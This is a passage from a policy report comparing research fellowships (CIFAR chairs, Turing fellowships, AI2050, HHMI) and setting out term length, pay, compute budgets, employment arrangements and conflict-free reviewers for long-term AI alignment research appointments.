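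Some alignment researchers hold these posts. CIFAR's chairs include Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety and whose chair CIFAR renewed in 2026. But they are a small minority, and they compete with people who use AI for drug discovery or build robots.

It is less clear how CIFAR decides on renewals. A CIFAR job advertisement mentions an International Scientific Advisory Committee that deals with nominations and reviews, but the announcement of the 2026 renewals gave no criteria. A committee reviewing a chair after five years will presumably look at what the holder did in that time. But the programme exists to bring leading AI researchers to Canada and keep them there, so a researcher with a job offer from California might have a better case for renewal than one who spent five years on a risky idea that failed.

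Renewal also depends on the Canadian government. The 2026 awards used up the last C$24 million of the C$162.2 million that CIFAR had for the chairs, according to *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026). In July 2025, CIFAR and the country's three national AI institutes had asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036. The government did not immediately agree, but in June 2026 it promised funding for about 70 more appointments in a new national strategy, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026).

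CIFAR said that the existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027, but for most of a year, even a chair with an excellent record could not be sure of funding for another term. HHMI investigators don't have this worry, because HHMI pays them from its own endowment. AI2050 has a similar weakness to CIFAR's program. Schmidt Futures, where it began in 2022, described the initial commitment as $125 million over five years, which is shorter than a single HHMI term.

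The Turing fellowships last as long as a Canadian chair, but a fellow should expect to look for other funding afterwards. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, gives five years as the maximum in *Turing AI Global Fellowships*. In an earlier version of the scheme, the same limit applied even to part-time fellows, who would have needed longer to do the same work (UKRI, 2021).

### What the money covers

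The Turing AI Global Fellowships come closest to HHMI's level of support. Each can cost up to £4.5 million over five years, or £900,000 a year. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution to the Alignment Project, that is about $1.2 million a year, compared with HHMI's average of nearly $1.6 million. The money is for moving to Britain, building a team and doing the research, and it should be enough to cover the fellow's salary as well.

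C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, says in its notice *EPSRC Turing AI Global Fellowships* that no more than five fellowships will be awarded across the whole of AI. Applicants must have spent at least the previous 24 months outside the UK, which rules out everyone already doing alignment research in London or Oxford. It is also too late to enter this round, since Cambridge set an internal deadline of 12 January 2026 and fellows must start by 1 February 2027.

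UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships*, another British scheme, are for established researchers without a background in core AI. They might suit a psychologist or biologist who wants to apply AI to a problem in their own subject, but few people already working on alignment would qualify. The fellowships last up to three years, and UKRI pays 80 percent of a cost of up to about £2.2 million.

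UKRI supports both the Global Fellowships and the Alignment Project. Five Global Fellowships would cost up to £22.5 million, and the whole Alignment Project has £27 million. That would fund six fellows at the maximum of £4.5 million each, whereas the Alignment Project's first round alone funded 60 projects.

The Canadian chairs are much cheaper. The C$24 million announced in 2026 comes to about C$570,000 for each of the 42 researchers, or C$114,000 a year if it lasts the full five years. That is less than a fifteenth of what HHMI spends on an investigator. Hemmadi describes the chairs as helping universities and AI institutes pay for faculty and their laboratories, so the rest of the money has to come from elsewhere. A chair is a useful contribution towards a professor the university wanted anyway, but it would not be enough to support a researcher with no other employer.

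AI2050 pays more per year than the Canadian chairs, although its average annual amount per fellow has fallen by about a fifth since 2024, while the term has grown from two years to three. In 2024 it had up to $12 million for 25 fellows over two years, an average of $240,000 a year each. In 2025, Schmidt Sciences had a little over $18 million for 28 fellows, and the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship* gives the term as three years, which works out to about $215,000 a year each. For 2026, Kohlhaas (2026), in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, reported up to $16 million for 28 more fellows over three years, or about $190,000 a year each. Fellows can get additional money for collaborations and computing.

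These averages combine two different awards. Early-career fellows in 2024 could receive up to $300,000 over two years, according to Stony Brook University's *Second Cohort of AI2050 Senior Fellows Named By Schmidt Futures*. If all 20 of them received the maximum, about $6 million would have remained for the five senior fellows, or $1.2 million each. A senior fellow might be able to run a small group on that, while an early-career fellow could perhaps hire one person.

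Researchers can combine these schemes, much as HHMI investigators combine their appointments with NIH grants. Grosse, who has a Canadian chair, also became an AI2050 senior fellow in 2024, for work on estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in rare ways that testing might miss. Bengio has a chair too, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, has an Alignment Project grant. A well-known researcher at a Canadian university can put together something like HHMI's support, with the chair as the long-lasting part. This takes several applications, but no single funder can end all of the support.

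CIFAR also appears more relaxed than HHMI about researchers' ties to companies. It lists Anthropic among Grosse's affiliations, and in 2026 it renewed the chair of Jeff Clune, who had recently co-founded a start-up that is trying to build self-improving AI. An alignment funder would have to decide whether to accept such ties.

Alignment research attracts money on HHMI's scale, but in other forms. Manifund describes AI Forge, a US government programme that makes awards of about $1.5 million for university research on AI interpretability and control. That is close to what HHMI spends on an investigator each year, but the award lasts only one year. Manifund also reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, is giving $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. This is nearly what HHMI spends on an investigator over a full term.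 A researcher with their own institute has more freedom than any fellow, but they also have to hire and manage people and raise more money. HHMI limits administrative work to spare its investigators this kind of job.

### Fellowships for newcomers

Many alignment fellowships last for months and are for people entering the field. Examples include MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and Anthropic's own fellowship. They typically provide a stipend, a mentor and a first research project. They also help the organisations identify potential hires. Like HHMI, they choose people rather than projects, but they are not meant to support independent careers.

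Other funders pay for the move into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and makes much smaller grants for short projects. According to Manifund, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,000. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers up to $500,000 for a career transition. Schmidt Sciences is advertising up to three places for fellows in residence in 2027, at $160,000 each, with alignment and interpretability among its priority subjects.

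A funder of long appointments would depend on schemes like these. HHMI can appoint people with long records because universities and NIH have already paid for their training and early work. In alignment, someone has to support promising people for the five or ten years before they have a record a panel could judge.

Doctoral fellowships have covered part of that period. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started an AI Fellowship in 2018 that supported doctoral students for up to five years, but it has since ended. The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship while it reconsiders the programme, and took no applications in autumn 2026. Google still funds doctoral students, though not specifically for alignment. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million for 148 students, or about $88,000 each.

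Even a five-year doctoral fellowship is quite different from an HHMI appointment. A student has a supervisor and a thesis to finish, and the support ends with the degree, so the funder never has to decide whether five years of independent work were good enough to justify renewal.

### A model for earlier careers

HHMI's experience requirement for new investigators would exclude many researchers in a field as young as alignment. Its Freeman Hrabowski Scholars programme is a better template for them. The scholars are HHMI employees who keep their laboratories at their own universities. According to HHMI, they receive a full salary, benefits and an annual research budget, and can apply for money to buy capital equipment. The appointment lasts five years and can be renewed once, for another five, after a successful progress evaluation.

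Early-career faculty with up to seven years of experience can apply. From 2026, HHMI also accepts postdoctoral researchers who are within two years of looking for a first faculty post, and those it selects hold a related HHMI fellowship until they have their own laboratory. A similar arrangement would be useful in alignment, where a promising researcher who finishes a doctorate can often choose between a short academic contract and a permanent job at an AI company. An offer that covered both the postdoctoral years and the first years of a laboratory would make the academic route less risky.

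The ten-year limit lets a small funder predict when places will become free, and means it never has to dismiss someone after 20 years. The limit is less harsh for HHMI's scholars because after ten years they will usually have enough experience to enter the investigator competition. An alignment funder that copied only the junior programme would release people in mid-career, possibly with nowhere comparable to apply.

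### The nearest match and the gaps

Among the schemes open to alignment researchers, the Canadian chair comes closest overall. It appears to give researchers more freedom than AI2050 or the Turing fellowships, and only the Turing fellowships match its five-year term. It is also the only one with a record of renewals, so it comes closest on the use of past work almost by default. Its funding is poor, and far below that of the Turing fellowships. A funder that paid Turing rates and renewed appointments as often as CIFAR does would offer most of the terms of the HHMI contract.

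The phase-out would still be missing. A university job partly makes up for this, because a professor who loses a Canadian chair still has a post and a salary, although their students may have to find other support. Independent researchers and those at nonprofit organisations have no such protection. The longer schemes also tend to exclude them, since the Canadian chairs are at universities and the Turing fellowships require an eligible UK research organisation as host.

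These researchers mostly have to rely on smaller grants. The Transformative AI Fund, which supports individuals and new organisations, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. It replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which ran from 2017 to August 2026, partly because the older fund's managers had met institutional friction over some grants, including those to individuals. The older fund lasted about nine years, as long as a single HHMI term and its phase-out.

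Funders made some longer commitments in 2026. The largest was Nvidia's promise of computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That could make an appointment in Britain cheaper to run, but it would not cover the researcher's salary. Among the schemes here, only an unusually generous grant from the GTR fund could give an alignment researcher outside a university five years of salary and research costs.

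## Setting the term, pay, research budget and employer

A funder that wants to cover independent alignment researchers' salaries and research costs for five or more years can start from HHMI's contract, but will have to write its own terms. Alignment researchers have much better-paid alternatives than most biologists do, and they need computing more than laboratory supplies. AI systems may also take over much of their work before a seven-year term ends.

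### The term

The main reason to offer seven years is that some alignment work is slow. A researcher may need three years to formulate a theory of corrigibility and longer to find out whether it applies to real systems. A doctoral student she hires in her first year will need about five years to finish. But before the seven years are up, AI systems might become better than the researcher at her own work, or change so much that the problems the funder hired her to study no longer matter.

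If such a change has the same chance *p* of happening each year, a term of *n* years lasts its full length with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of the change | Three-year term runs its course | Seven-year term runs its course | Average full years before the change, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 6.2 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

If the risk of such a change is 3 percent a year, the funder can mostly ignore it. At 20 percent, a three-year term has about an even chance of ending before the change comes, and a seven-year term probably won't. At 50 percent, the change will probably come before either term ends, so a shorter term helps little, and how quickly the funder can redirect the money matters more.

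The risk is also much worse for slow work than for risky work. In the earlier example, trying the new method instead of the familiar one loses 0.1 expected successes in the first year and gains 0.16 in each later year. With seven years ahead, the new method is just worth trying even if there is a 50 percent chance each year that the change arrives and later successes stop counting. But a project that produces nothing until the end of its fifth year has an 86 percent chance of reaching that point before the change if the yearly chance of the change is 3 percent, a 33 percent chance if it is 20 percent, and a 3 percent chance if it is 50 percent.

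### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about the rate by more than a factor of ten, partly because they are forecasting different events. The low figure comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute defined this as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

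The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, or about 1.7 percent a year. The rate then rises to about 2.6 percent a year until 2050.

The high figure comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They wrote about fourteen months before that date, so the annual equivalent is roughly 30 to 60 percent. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone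 than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

That last event is the closest to what would make an alignment appointment obsolete, but AI could automate most alignment research well before it outperforms lawyers and accountants. The panel's rate is therefore probably too low for this purpose, even if it is right for the question the panel was asked. The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

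The AI Futures forecast also has weaknesses. It relies most on an estimate by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. They also assume there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they argue for one. If governments or companies did slow down, human alignment researchers would have more time, and the case for long appointments would be much stronger.

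The group's forecasts have moved a lot, too. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), its researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. The sharp revision came less than three months later, prompted by an acceleration that had less than a 4 percent chance under even the group's most aggressive model.

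OpenAI aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028, when an investigator who started in September 2027 would be six months into her term. The company's agents still need a lot of help. The Rundown AI reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

A funder that gives weight to both forecasts should work out the term's chances under each rate and average those, rather than average the rates. Suppose it thinks 3 percent and 50 percent a year are equally likely to be right. A seven-year term then has a 41 percent chance of ending before the change happens, compared with 12 percent at the average rate of 26.5 percent. If three years pass without the change, the funder should be 88 percent confident in the low rate, and the chance of getting through the remaining four years without it is 79 percent. Since the funder will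 learn so much in the first few years, it should want a contract that can be adjusted.

### Fixed, rolling or reopened

A fixed seven-year term is the strongest promise and the easiest to explain, but also the slowest to change. If the funder concludes after two years that the money would do more good elsewhere, it must still pay for five more years, or seven if it copies HHMI's two-year phase-out.

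A rolling term starts at, say, three years, and the funder adds a year at the end of each year. If the funder declines, the researcher has two years left, the same as HHMI's phase-out. The funder is never committed to more than three years at a time, and a researcher who keeps getting extensions could stay for decades. But the yearly decision can easily become a review. Manso's argument against short contracts then applies, because the researcher will want something to show every year. Making the extension automatic unless the funder gives written reasons would help, though a nervous researcher might still choose safe projects.

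The remaining option is a seven-year term with a clause that reopens it after a stated event. The event has to concern AI rather than the investigator's results, or the funder could use the clause to remove someone whose work disappointed it. Outsiders also have to be able to check whether it has happened. The AI Futures definition would be hard to use because it depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's event depends on a panel's agreement, which is a better model for a contract. The funder and the investigator could name five outside people in advance and reopen the appointment if three of them agreed that AI systems were doing most alignment research without human direction.

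Reopening the contract need not mean dismissing the investigator. If AI systems can do most of the research, an investigator who is good at choosing problems and checking results may become more valuable, and it might make sense to spend less on staff and more on computing. The contract should guarantee at least two years of support after any decision to stop, so that students have time to finish or move. If the funder decided to stop at the end of the second year and gave the minimum two years of support, it would save three of the five remaining years of funding.

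The seven-year term with a reopening clause seems best for theorists and others doing slow work. A rolling term makes more sense for experimenters who expect publishable results every year anyway, because the yearly decision would distort their choices less. A funder should offer a fixed seven years without the reopening clause only if it is confident in something like the panel's rate.

### Pay

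Alignment researchers at AI companies earn far more than most academics. In early 2026, Anthropic advertised a San Francisco job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, at $350,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity and benefits. It advertised a London job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026), at £250,000 to £270,000, or roughly $335,000 to $360,000.

The best-paying nonprofits come close to this, apart from the equity. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) listed salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 for researchers, and *Member of Technical Staff, Research* said METR might pay exceptional people much more. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, and METR matches retirement contributions up to 8 percent of salary.

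University pay varies widely by country, subject and seniority. If an American computer science professor earns $200,000 a year, the middle of Anthropic's San Francisco salary range, $425,000, is $225,000 higher. Equity could make the gap several times larger.

No appointment could match the highest offers. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese analysis of AI pay, describes 2025 reports that Meta was offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of compensation. These offers were for people building Meta's most advanced models, so they are a poor guide to what most alignment researchers could earn.

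An appointment may not have to close the whole ordinary pay gap, because some researchers will accept less money for independence. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic to join METR, believing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. METR's salaries are close to Anthropic's, so Benton's move is evidence that someone will give up further equity for independence, but little evidence of who would accept a professor's salary.

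In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) explain why they stayed at Stanford and the University of Texas, but they also describe friends and colleagues leaving both universities for AI companies. Besides money, the companies offer researchers access to models months before the public can use them.

The program could reasonably aim to close most of the salary gap and ignore equity. Paying $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's San Francisco range, would close two-thirds of that gap. A typical METR researcher would take a pay cut of about 10%, and someone at a company would lose more, depending on their equity. In return they would get seven years of secure support, which neither employer advertises. This might appeal most to people with families or mortgages, who find a series of one-year grants hardest to live on.

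Paying much more would probably move researchers between employers more than it would increase their number. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in August that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough qualified people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report. METR had 35 staff at the time. A $600,000 appointment might go to one of them, in which case alignment research as a whole would gain little.

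Higher pay also leaves less money for research. If benefits cost 25 percent of salary and the host charges 10 percent for overheads, each extra $100,000 of annual salary costs the funder about $960,000 over seven years. HHMI sets its investigators' salaries on a common scale for laboratory heads. A new funder should probably do the same, perhaps adjusting for local living costs. Otherwise, higher salaries for the people with the best outside offers will take money that others need for research.

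### What one appointment costs

The biggest uncertainty in the research budget is spending on AI agents, systems that write code, run experiments and carry out other long tasks with little supervision. Tunguz (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used about $14 worth of model computing a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. Researchers at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day. Willison (2026), describing the same OpenAI chart, puts the median at around $150 a day in June, so most of the rise came between June and mid-August.

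The costs below are for a small theory group and a small experimental group. The theorist has a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student, and all three use agents at OpenAI's median rate for June. The experimenter has an engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and two students, and all five use agents at the August rate. Both groups work 250 days a year. The engineer's salary is at the bottom of METR's range. Overheads are 10 percent of everything except computing, which is the limit the Foresight Institute set in a recent call for proposals, according to Manifund. The other figures are assumptions that a funder should replace with local ones.

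| Yearly cost, in thousands of dollars | Theorist | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, with benefits | 438 | 438 |
| Research engineer, with benefits | – | 357 |
| Postdoctoral researcher, with benefits | 150 | 150 |
| Doctoral students, with tuition | 90 | 180 |
| AI agents | 113 | 750 |
| Other computing, mainly for running and training models | 20 | 500 |
| Travel, visitors and equipment | 40 | 60 |
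| Space and administration | 72 | 119 |
| **Total** | **923** | **2,554** |

The theorist costs about 40 percent less than HHMI's average of nearly $1.6 million a year, and the experimenter about 60 percent more. Over seven years, the theorist costs about $6.5 million and the experimenter $17.9 million, rising to $8.3 million and $23 million with a full two-year phase-out. If the funder gave the experimenter only HHMI's average and she kept the same staff, she would have about $270,000 a year for computing, roughly a fifth of the amount in the table.

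These totals depend heavily on how much the groups use agents. The theorist's group would cost $1.26 million a year if it used them at the August rate, which is quite possible because checking proofs and searching for counterexamples can use a lot of computing. The experimenter's group would cost about $2 million at the June rate. A single member of either group who used agents as much as a 90th-percentile OpenAI researcher would spend $1.75 million in a working year, more than HHMI spends on an entire investigator.

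It would be premature for a funder to cut the engineer from the experimental budget and rely on agents to save money, though the funder might let the investigator decide. OpenAI's agents did more than three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, according to Fortune (2026). But Tunguz points out that an agent running around the clock works three eight-hour shifts a day, so the ratio could partly measure hours instead of useful results. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began, but they had more computing power by then, so it is hard to isolate the agents' contribution.

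Computing use rose 40-fold in under five months, so no one can sensibly fix a computing budget for seven years. The funder could guarantee the money for people and set the computing budget every year, with a minimum in the contract. HHMI similarly keeps expensive equipment outside its core support. The yearly decision should depend on prices and the group's needs, so it doesn't become another review of the investigator.

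Someone also needs to monitor computing budgets. In *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile commentary on METR, Ottenheimer (2026) notes METR's disclosure that someone had used a stolen access key to spend about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. That is more than the experimenter's yearly budget for running and training models. Spending limits and alerts are cheap, but an investigator working alone may forget to set them.

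### Who employs the investigator

The funder can employ the investigator, or give the money to a host institution or to the investigator. HHMI employs its scientists partly because it is a medical research organisation, a status that US tax law reserves for organisations conducting medical research in conjunction with a hospital. An alignment funder could not obtain that status.

Direct employment also lets the funder set its own salary scale and lets an investigator change hosts without changing employer. The host university has less power to make her teach more. But the funder has to handle payroll, insurance and employment contracts wherever its investigators live. HHMI can spread this work over a large staff and field offices. For a programme with five investigators in three countries, it would be a large expense.

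A grant to a host institution avoids most of this work. The university or nonprofit already has offices, payroll and lawyers, and a professor keeps her job if the grant ends. But the host legally controls the money. A university may refuse to pay one professor $350,000 when her colleagues earn far less, or may charge high overheads. The agreement should fix the overhead rate and let the investigator decide how to spend the research budget. HHMI requires similar freedom for the gifts it makes to hosts when an appointment ends. The investigator should also be able to take the remaining money to a new host. HHMI allows transfers even during a phase-out, if at least twelve months of the appointment will remain after the move.

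A grant paid directly to the researcher gives her the most control but the least protection. In the United States she would owe income tax on the part she lives on and have to arrange her own health insurance. If the grant also covered an engineer and half a million dollars of computing, she would be running a small business. A theorist working alone for a year or two could manage this, but for a group of five over seven years, the administration would take up much of the time the appointment was supposed to free.

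US tax law also makes these grants harder for private foundations, which are charities funded mainly by one person, family or company. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20 percent tax on a foundation's grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes. To avoid the tax, the foundation must choose recipients by an objective and nondiscriminatory procedure that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has approved in advance, and collect reports from them at least once a year. A foundation can meet these conditions, but it should apply for approval before it announces a competition. Public charities, which draw on wider support, do not need the approval.

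If the foundation picks the researcher and the university merely passes on the money, the IRS may treat it as a grant to the individual. Treasury regulations let the foundation suggest a name, but the university has to supervise the work and control the selection, which is hard to reconcile with a programme in which the funder chooses people. It is safest to get the selection procedure approved whether the money goes to the researcher directly or through a university. Employing researchers directly avoids the issue, because salaries that a foundation pays its own employees do not normally count as grants.

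The choice of employer can also affect who can accept. METR (2026) tells foreign applicants that, as a nonprofit, it can probably sponsor a type of US work visa exempt from the annual limit. Universities can do the same. A funder that only makes grants might not qualify, and a researcher with an individual grant would have no employer to sponsor her.

### Intellectual property and company models

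Patents matter less in alignment than in biomedicine. The main products are papers, code, data and sometimes trained models, and they do the most good when other researchers can use them. The simplest rule is that the investigator publishes her work under an open licence, except for anything that would help people misuse AI systems. If the grant goes to a host institution, the host will often own the code, so the funder has to get the host to agree to open licensing before paying. If the grant goes directly to the investigator, she would normally own her work unless the grant provided otherwise.

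Access to company models is harder to arrange, because an investigator cannot buy it for a model that the company has not released. Even when a model is released, she can often only send it questions, and interpretability research requires examining its internal activity. She can do that research on models whose weights are public, but the results may not apply to the most advanced systems.

Companies sometimes give outsiders access, but they set the terms. In Ottenheimer's account of METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents, METR worked on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI had assembled, and used about $400,000 in donated credits. OpenAI could redact the report and commented on its tone and emphasis. Ottenheimer is a critic and chose the least flattering details, but if METR had to accept such terms, a researcher without an institution's backing is unlikely to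 get better ones. A host or an employing funder can negotiate for all its investigators at once and, before anyone starts work, can insist on the right to publish.

An investigator could also spend time at a company. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. HHMI does not let investigators take their appointments to companies, but an alignment appointment should allow a residency like this because six months is only 7 percent of a seven-year term. The funder could suspend the investigator's salary while the company pays her and add the time to the end of the term.

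### Researchers without a host

Some good candidates will not be affiliated with a university or nonprofit. They have few funding options, especially since the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Manifund reports that the safety fund set up by Mercor, an AI training-data company, pays only institutions. ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research, funds individuals outside academia but doesn't publish grant sizes.

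An existing charity could act as a fiscal sponsor, receiving the grant, employing the researcher and handling the accounts for a fee. This is quick to arrange and may be enough for one or two people. For a larger group, the funder could help set up a small nonprofit to employ them all. The nonprofit would also negotiate access to AI companies' models, monitor computing costs and sponsor visas.

For most programmes, it is probably best to give the grant to an investigator's host if she has one, and otherwise to have a sponsor or shared nonprofit employ her. Employing investigators directly is worth the trouble only if the funder expects to support a few dozen people for a long time. Grants to individuals are useful in the months before an appointment begins, while a candidate leaves her old job and finds somewhere to work.

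## Finding reviewers without a stake in the result

The funder will need advice on whom to appoint and, seven years later, whom to renew. HHMI can get this advice from eminent biologists who have little to gain from the decision. In alignment, many of the people who understand a candidate's work have collaborated with her, compete with her or take money from the same funder.

### How HHMI finds its reviewers

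HHMI has a standing Scientific Review Board that helps review new candidates and investigators due for reappointment. HHMI lists 35 members, who together cover the fields its investigators work in. A separate Medical Advisory Board of 12 scientists advises HHMI's leadership on matters including whether to renew an investigator's term.

All 47 have their main jobs elsewhere, mostly at universities and research institutes, with one each at the drug companies Vertex and Genentech. Their careers don't depend on HHMI, so they are free to give it unwelcome opinions. Twelve of the 35 review board members work outside the United States, where HHMI appoints no investigators, so they aren't competing for its money either. If a member has worked closely with an investigator, HHMI has plenty of others who haven't.

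As a further safeguard, NIH separates scoring from funding. *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) describes the process. Three members of a review panel read each application, the whole panel discusses roughly the better half, and everyone then submits a final score anonymously. The reviewers ignore budgets. NIH's institutes then generally fund applications in order of score until the money runs out. But the paper warns that researchers in emerging fields may struggle to find a suitable panel.

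### How many reviewers alignment has

Many of the roughly 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 were too junior to judge seven years of someone else's research. Suppose a fifth of them, or 120, are senior enough, and half of those work at AI companies.

Suppose also that the funder supports half of the senior researchers outside the companies. This is a reasonable guess for Coefficient Giving, which accounts for a little over half of the money that funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. That table counts some money twice, and part of Coefficient's total may go to other risks. The table below removes people with each type of conflict in turn, for a single candidate.

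| Who remains | Share removed | At AI companies | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not supported by the same funder | Half of those elsewhere | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Not at the candidate's workplace | A tenth | 54 | 27 | 81 |
| Not a mentor, student or co-author | A quarter | 41 | 20 | 61 |
| Not bidding for the same money | A quarter | 30 | 15 | 46 |
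| Know the candidate's subject well | Four-fifths | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Of the 46 people with no obvious conflict, nine know the subject, and only three of those work outside the AI companies. A funder may well want to limit how many reviewers come from the companies, which might hope to hire the candidate or dislike what she publishes about their models.

All of these fractions are guesses. The number of people left falls from nine to five if a tenth of the 600 are senior instead of a fifth, and rises to 14 if three-tenths are. The method also removes too many people, because it treats the conflicts as unrelated when co-authors often share an employer and a funder. But some of the nine will decline to review.

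A small new funder can find independent reviewers more easily than one that dominates the field. A funder that supported only a tenth of the senior researchers outside the companies would have 11 or 12 suitable reviewers left, about half of them outside the companies. If it supported nine-tenths, it would have about seven left, of whom probably at most one would work outside the companies.

Finding a panel with no ties to any of several candidates would be much harder. With five candidates and the same assumptions, only about nine people in the field would have no conflict with any of them, and those nine might not know the relevant subjects. The funder will have to accept panelists with some ties and ask them to step aside for particular cases.

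### Overlaps that already exist

Funders in the field already share advisers. Manifund lists five members of the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, including JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Schmidt Sciences and Zhang's fund also both back the Alignment Project. If Schmidt Sciences turned down a researcher on Zhang's advice, the researcher could not count on a fresh opinion from Zhang's fund.

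Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, lets several donors fund projects together on the advice of part-time evaluators. Its fifteen evaluators include Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the best-known proponents of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine evaluators, including Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, another Lightcone evaluator.

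Donors want advice from people who know the field well. But some of these people have argued in public for years about which research is worth doing, and would struggle to be neutral about an investigator whose work assumes they are wrong. A rule about financial conflicts would not cover this, since they may have no financial stake in the decision.

Government programmes have the same difficulty. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and leads a project that the programme funds. Kahl worries that each role can follow its own rules without anybody checking how the two roles fit together. The overlap doesn't mean that Bengio had any say over the grant.

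Critics have found similar ties among organisations that test AI systems. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces people who have moved between the twelve testing organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and their funders or AI companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a United Nations expert panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. Although such ties are weak evidence of biased judgements, they strongly suggest that a new funder will also have trouble finding reviewers without a stake in the result.

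### Outsiders, rivals and foreigners

The most obvious remedy is to use reviewers from adjacent fields. A complexity theorist who has never worked on alignment can check a proof about whether one AI system can supervise another, and probably has no ties to the person who wrote it. But she may not know whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real systems, or whether anybody in alignment needed the result.

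Even specialists can misjudge which projects are worth pursuing. Azoulay and colleagues describe how Mario Capecchi applied to NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had strong results and NIH renewed the grant enthusiastically. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Reviewers from other fields would probably make such mistakes more often, and alignment research may not produce a result clear enough to correct them.

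The pool of outside reviewers also shrinks as the field recruits from it. The Alignment Project has used grants to draw in economists and physicists, the sort of people who might have reviewed for it. Once they want a second grant, they have the same conflict of interest as everyone else in the field.

A funder could instead accept that reviewers have strong views and balance the panel between rival schools, but the two sides might then trade votes. Suppose three theorists and three experimentalists review one weak candidate from each school. Each group cares more about renewing its own candidate than rejecting the other's, so they agree to renew both. Keeping final scores anonymous, as NIH does, makes such a deal harder to enforce, though people on a panel of six can often guess who voted how. It helps more to include enough reviewers from outside both schools that their votes can decide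 the outcome.

Another possible remedy is to use foreign reviewers, as HHMI does, but this would help less in alignment because the funders work across borders. The GTR fund, for example, has no geographic focus, so a reviewer in Singapore may want money from the same funder as a candidate in Berkeley.

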